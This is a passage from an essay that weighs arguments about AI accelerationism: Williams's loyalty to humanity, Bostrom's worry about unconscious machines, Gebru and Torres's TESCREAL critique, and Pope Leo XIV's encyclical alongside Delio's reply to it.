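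The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and thought people may be loyal to their own kind without believing that humans matter most in the universe. Parents, similarly, may care most about their own children without thinking them the best in the world. Williams imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us, and thought that anyone who sided with them had misunderstood what ethics is for. Loyalty to humanity can't excuse cruelty to other minds, but it can give people a reason to want a human future.

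### Growth without anyone to enjoy it

Intelligence can also grow while the things people value disappear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future with astonishing technology whose machines have no experiences, and compared it to "a Disneyland without children". Beff Jezos and bayeslord reply that nobody needs to worry about such "zombie" minds, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a threshold.

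They might be right, but nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to support such confidence. Chess programs beat every human player, and we have little reason to think they enjoy winning. Even if all successful minds were conscious, they might still be miserable, since pain can help an animal succeed. Supporters of e/acc also concede the main point with this reply, because they treat consciousness as worth preserving and not merely as a way to use more energy.

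Another objection is that an inevitable process needs no help. In the 1890s the German philosopher Rudolf Stammler raised it against Marxists, who were organising to bring about a revolution they considered certain. He remarked that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the Moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov answered that people's actions are among the causes of a revolution but not of an eclipse. This is a good answer, and accelerationists can borrow it, since AI will not arrive unless people build it. But if their efforts affect what happens, so do other people's efforts to slow AI down or change what it becomes, and accelerationists can't dismiss those efforts by calling AI inevitable.

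Vinge held that competition makes superhuman intelligence very hard to stop, but that people can still influence how it begins and therefore what follows. On that view, the practical question is which machines to build and under what conditions. A trend towards greater intelligence does not answer that question, because cruel and kind superintelligences would both continue the trend.

### Gebru and Torres

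In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attacked the movements behind much of this thinking. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (here, the hope of spreading mind through the universe), rationalism (the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky), effective altruism (which tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future).

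Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a hope of utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task. They trace this hope to early twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Their best example is Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. They claim that the race to build AGI already harms people through exploitative labour, biased systems and the concentration of power. They also argue that engineers can't properly test a machine meant to do everything, and recommend systems with a definite purpose.

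In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory. They also complained that the argument ignored left-wing transhumanists, who want everyone to share the benefits of technology. The seven movements also disagree about what to do, so a single label makes opponents look like allies. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, while Beff Jezos and bayeslord complain about the "anti-AGI factions" of effective altruism.

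Their ancestry doesn't refute them either. Most transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, while American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws, many of them by force. Gebru and Torres can reply that free choices may still rest on the belief that more intelligent lives are worth more. This is a fair warning to anyone who ranks beings by intelligence, as premise 2 encourages. It doesn't apply to everyone who wants to cure disease or prevent extinction.

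Their argument about testing doesn't depend on this history and deserves more attention than the acronym. METR and others do test general systems on many separate tasks, but good results on those tasks can't guarantee safe behaviour on every other task.

### "Remain" or "become"

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published on 25 May 2026, says that people have "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human" (quoted in LaPresse, 2026). It holds that no machine can replace the humanity that God has given and revealed fully in Christ.

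At the encyclical's launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands (2026) said it objects to ideologies that present machine consciousness, total autonomy and escape from human limits as a kind of salvation. The encyclical warns that these ideologies create new dependencies and inequalities. It holds that limits help people learn compassion and generosity, and depend on each other in a healthy way. Rowlands stressed that the Church has a positive view of tools that relieve suffering and serve a clear good.

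The claim about limits is plausible for some limits. Parents learn patience from children who cannot yet do things for themselves. But eradicating smallpox removed a terrible limit on human life, and there is no sign that it made people less compassionate. The encyclical doesn't oppose medicine, so its defenders can agree, but they then need to explain which limits are worth keeping.

Delio thinks the encyclical is too cautious for a different reason. In *Teilhard de Chardin points to what Pope Leo missed in 'Magnifica Humanitas'* (2026), she takes "remain" to be its most revealing word because it treats humanity as something finished that must be protected, whereas Teilhard would say "become". She argues that if relationships make us persons, as Leo himself teaches, then a new network of relationships through machines could develop personhood further. In the same National Catholic Reporter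 column, she praises Leo's concern for workers, his refusal to reduce people to data and his belief that love depends on our being finite. Another of her essays, quoted in Anglican Down Under's *Who or what is a person?* (2026), is harsher and blames the Church's rigid idea of the person rather than AI.

Delio's reading of the encyclical is somewhat one-sided. Vatican News' *The Encyclical Letter* highlights the encyclical's hope that people will "grow towards the fullness of our humanity". Leo and Delio both allow for growth, but Leo thinks its pattern is already known in Christ, while Delio thinks it is still emerging through evolution.

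Delio also thinks people turn to AI for advice and love because the Church taught them to look for God outside themselves. A simpler explanation is that chatbots are patient and available at any hour. People with no religious upbringing also use them for company.

The word "become" leaves the same gap as the argument from cosmic evolution, because people can become crueller as well as kinder. Delio sees this and asks how technology can lead towards "greater love rather than mere complexity". That is a good standard, but she can't derive it from the growth of complexity if she needs it to judge that growth. She answers that God is drawing evolution towards love. If so, the direction of the world would carry moral authority, and Moore explicitly excluded views with such metaphysical assumptions from his objection. But that authority would come from God's goodness, and someone who doubts that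 God directs evolution can't get it from the fossil record or computer prices.
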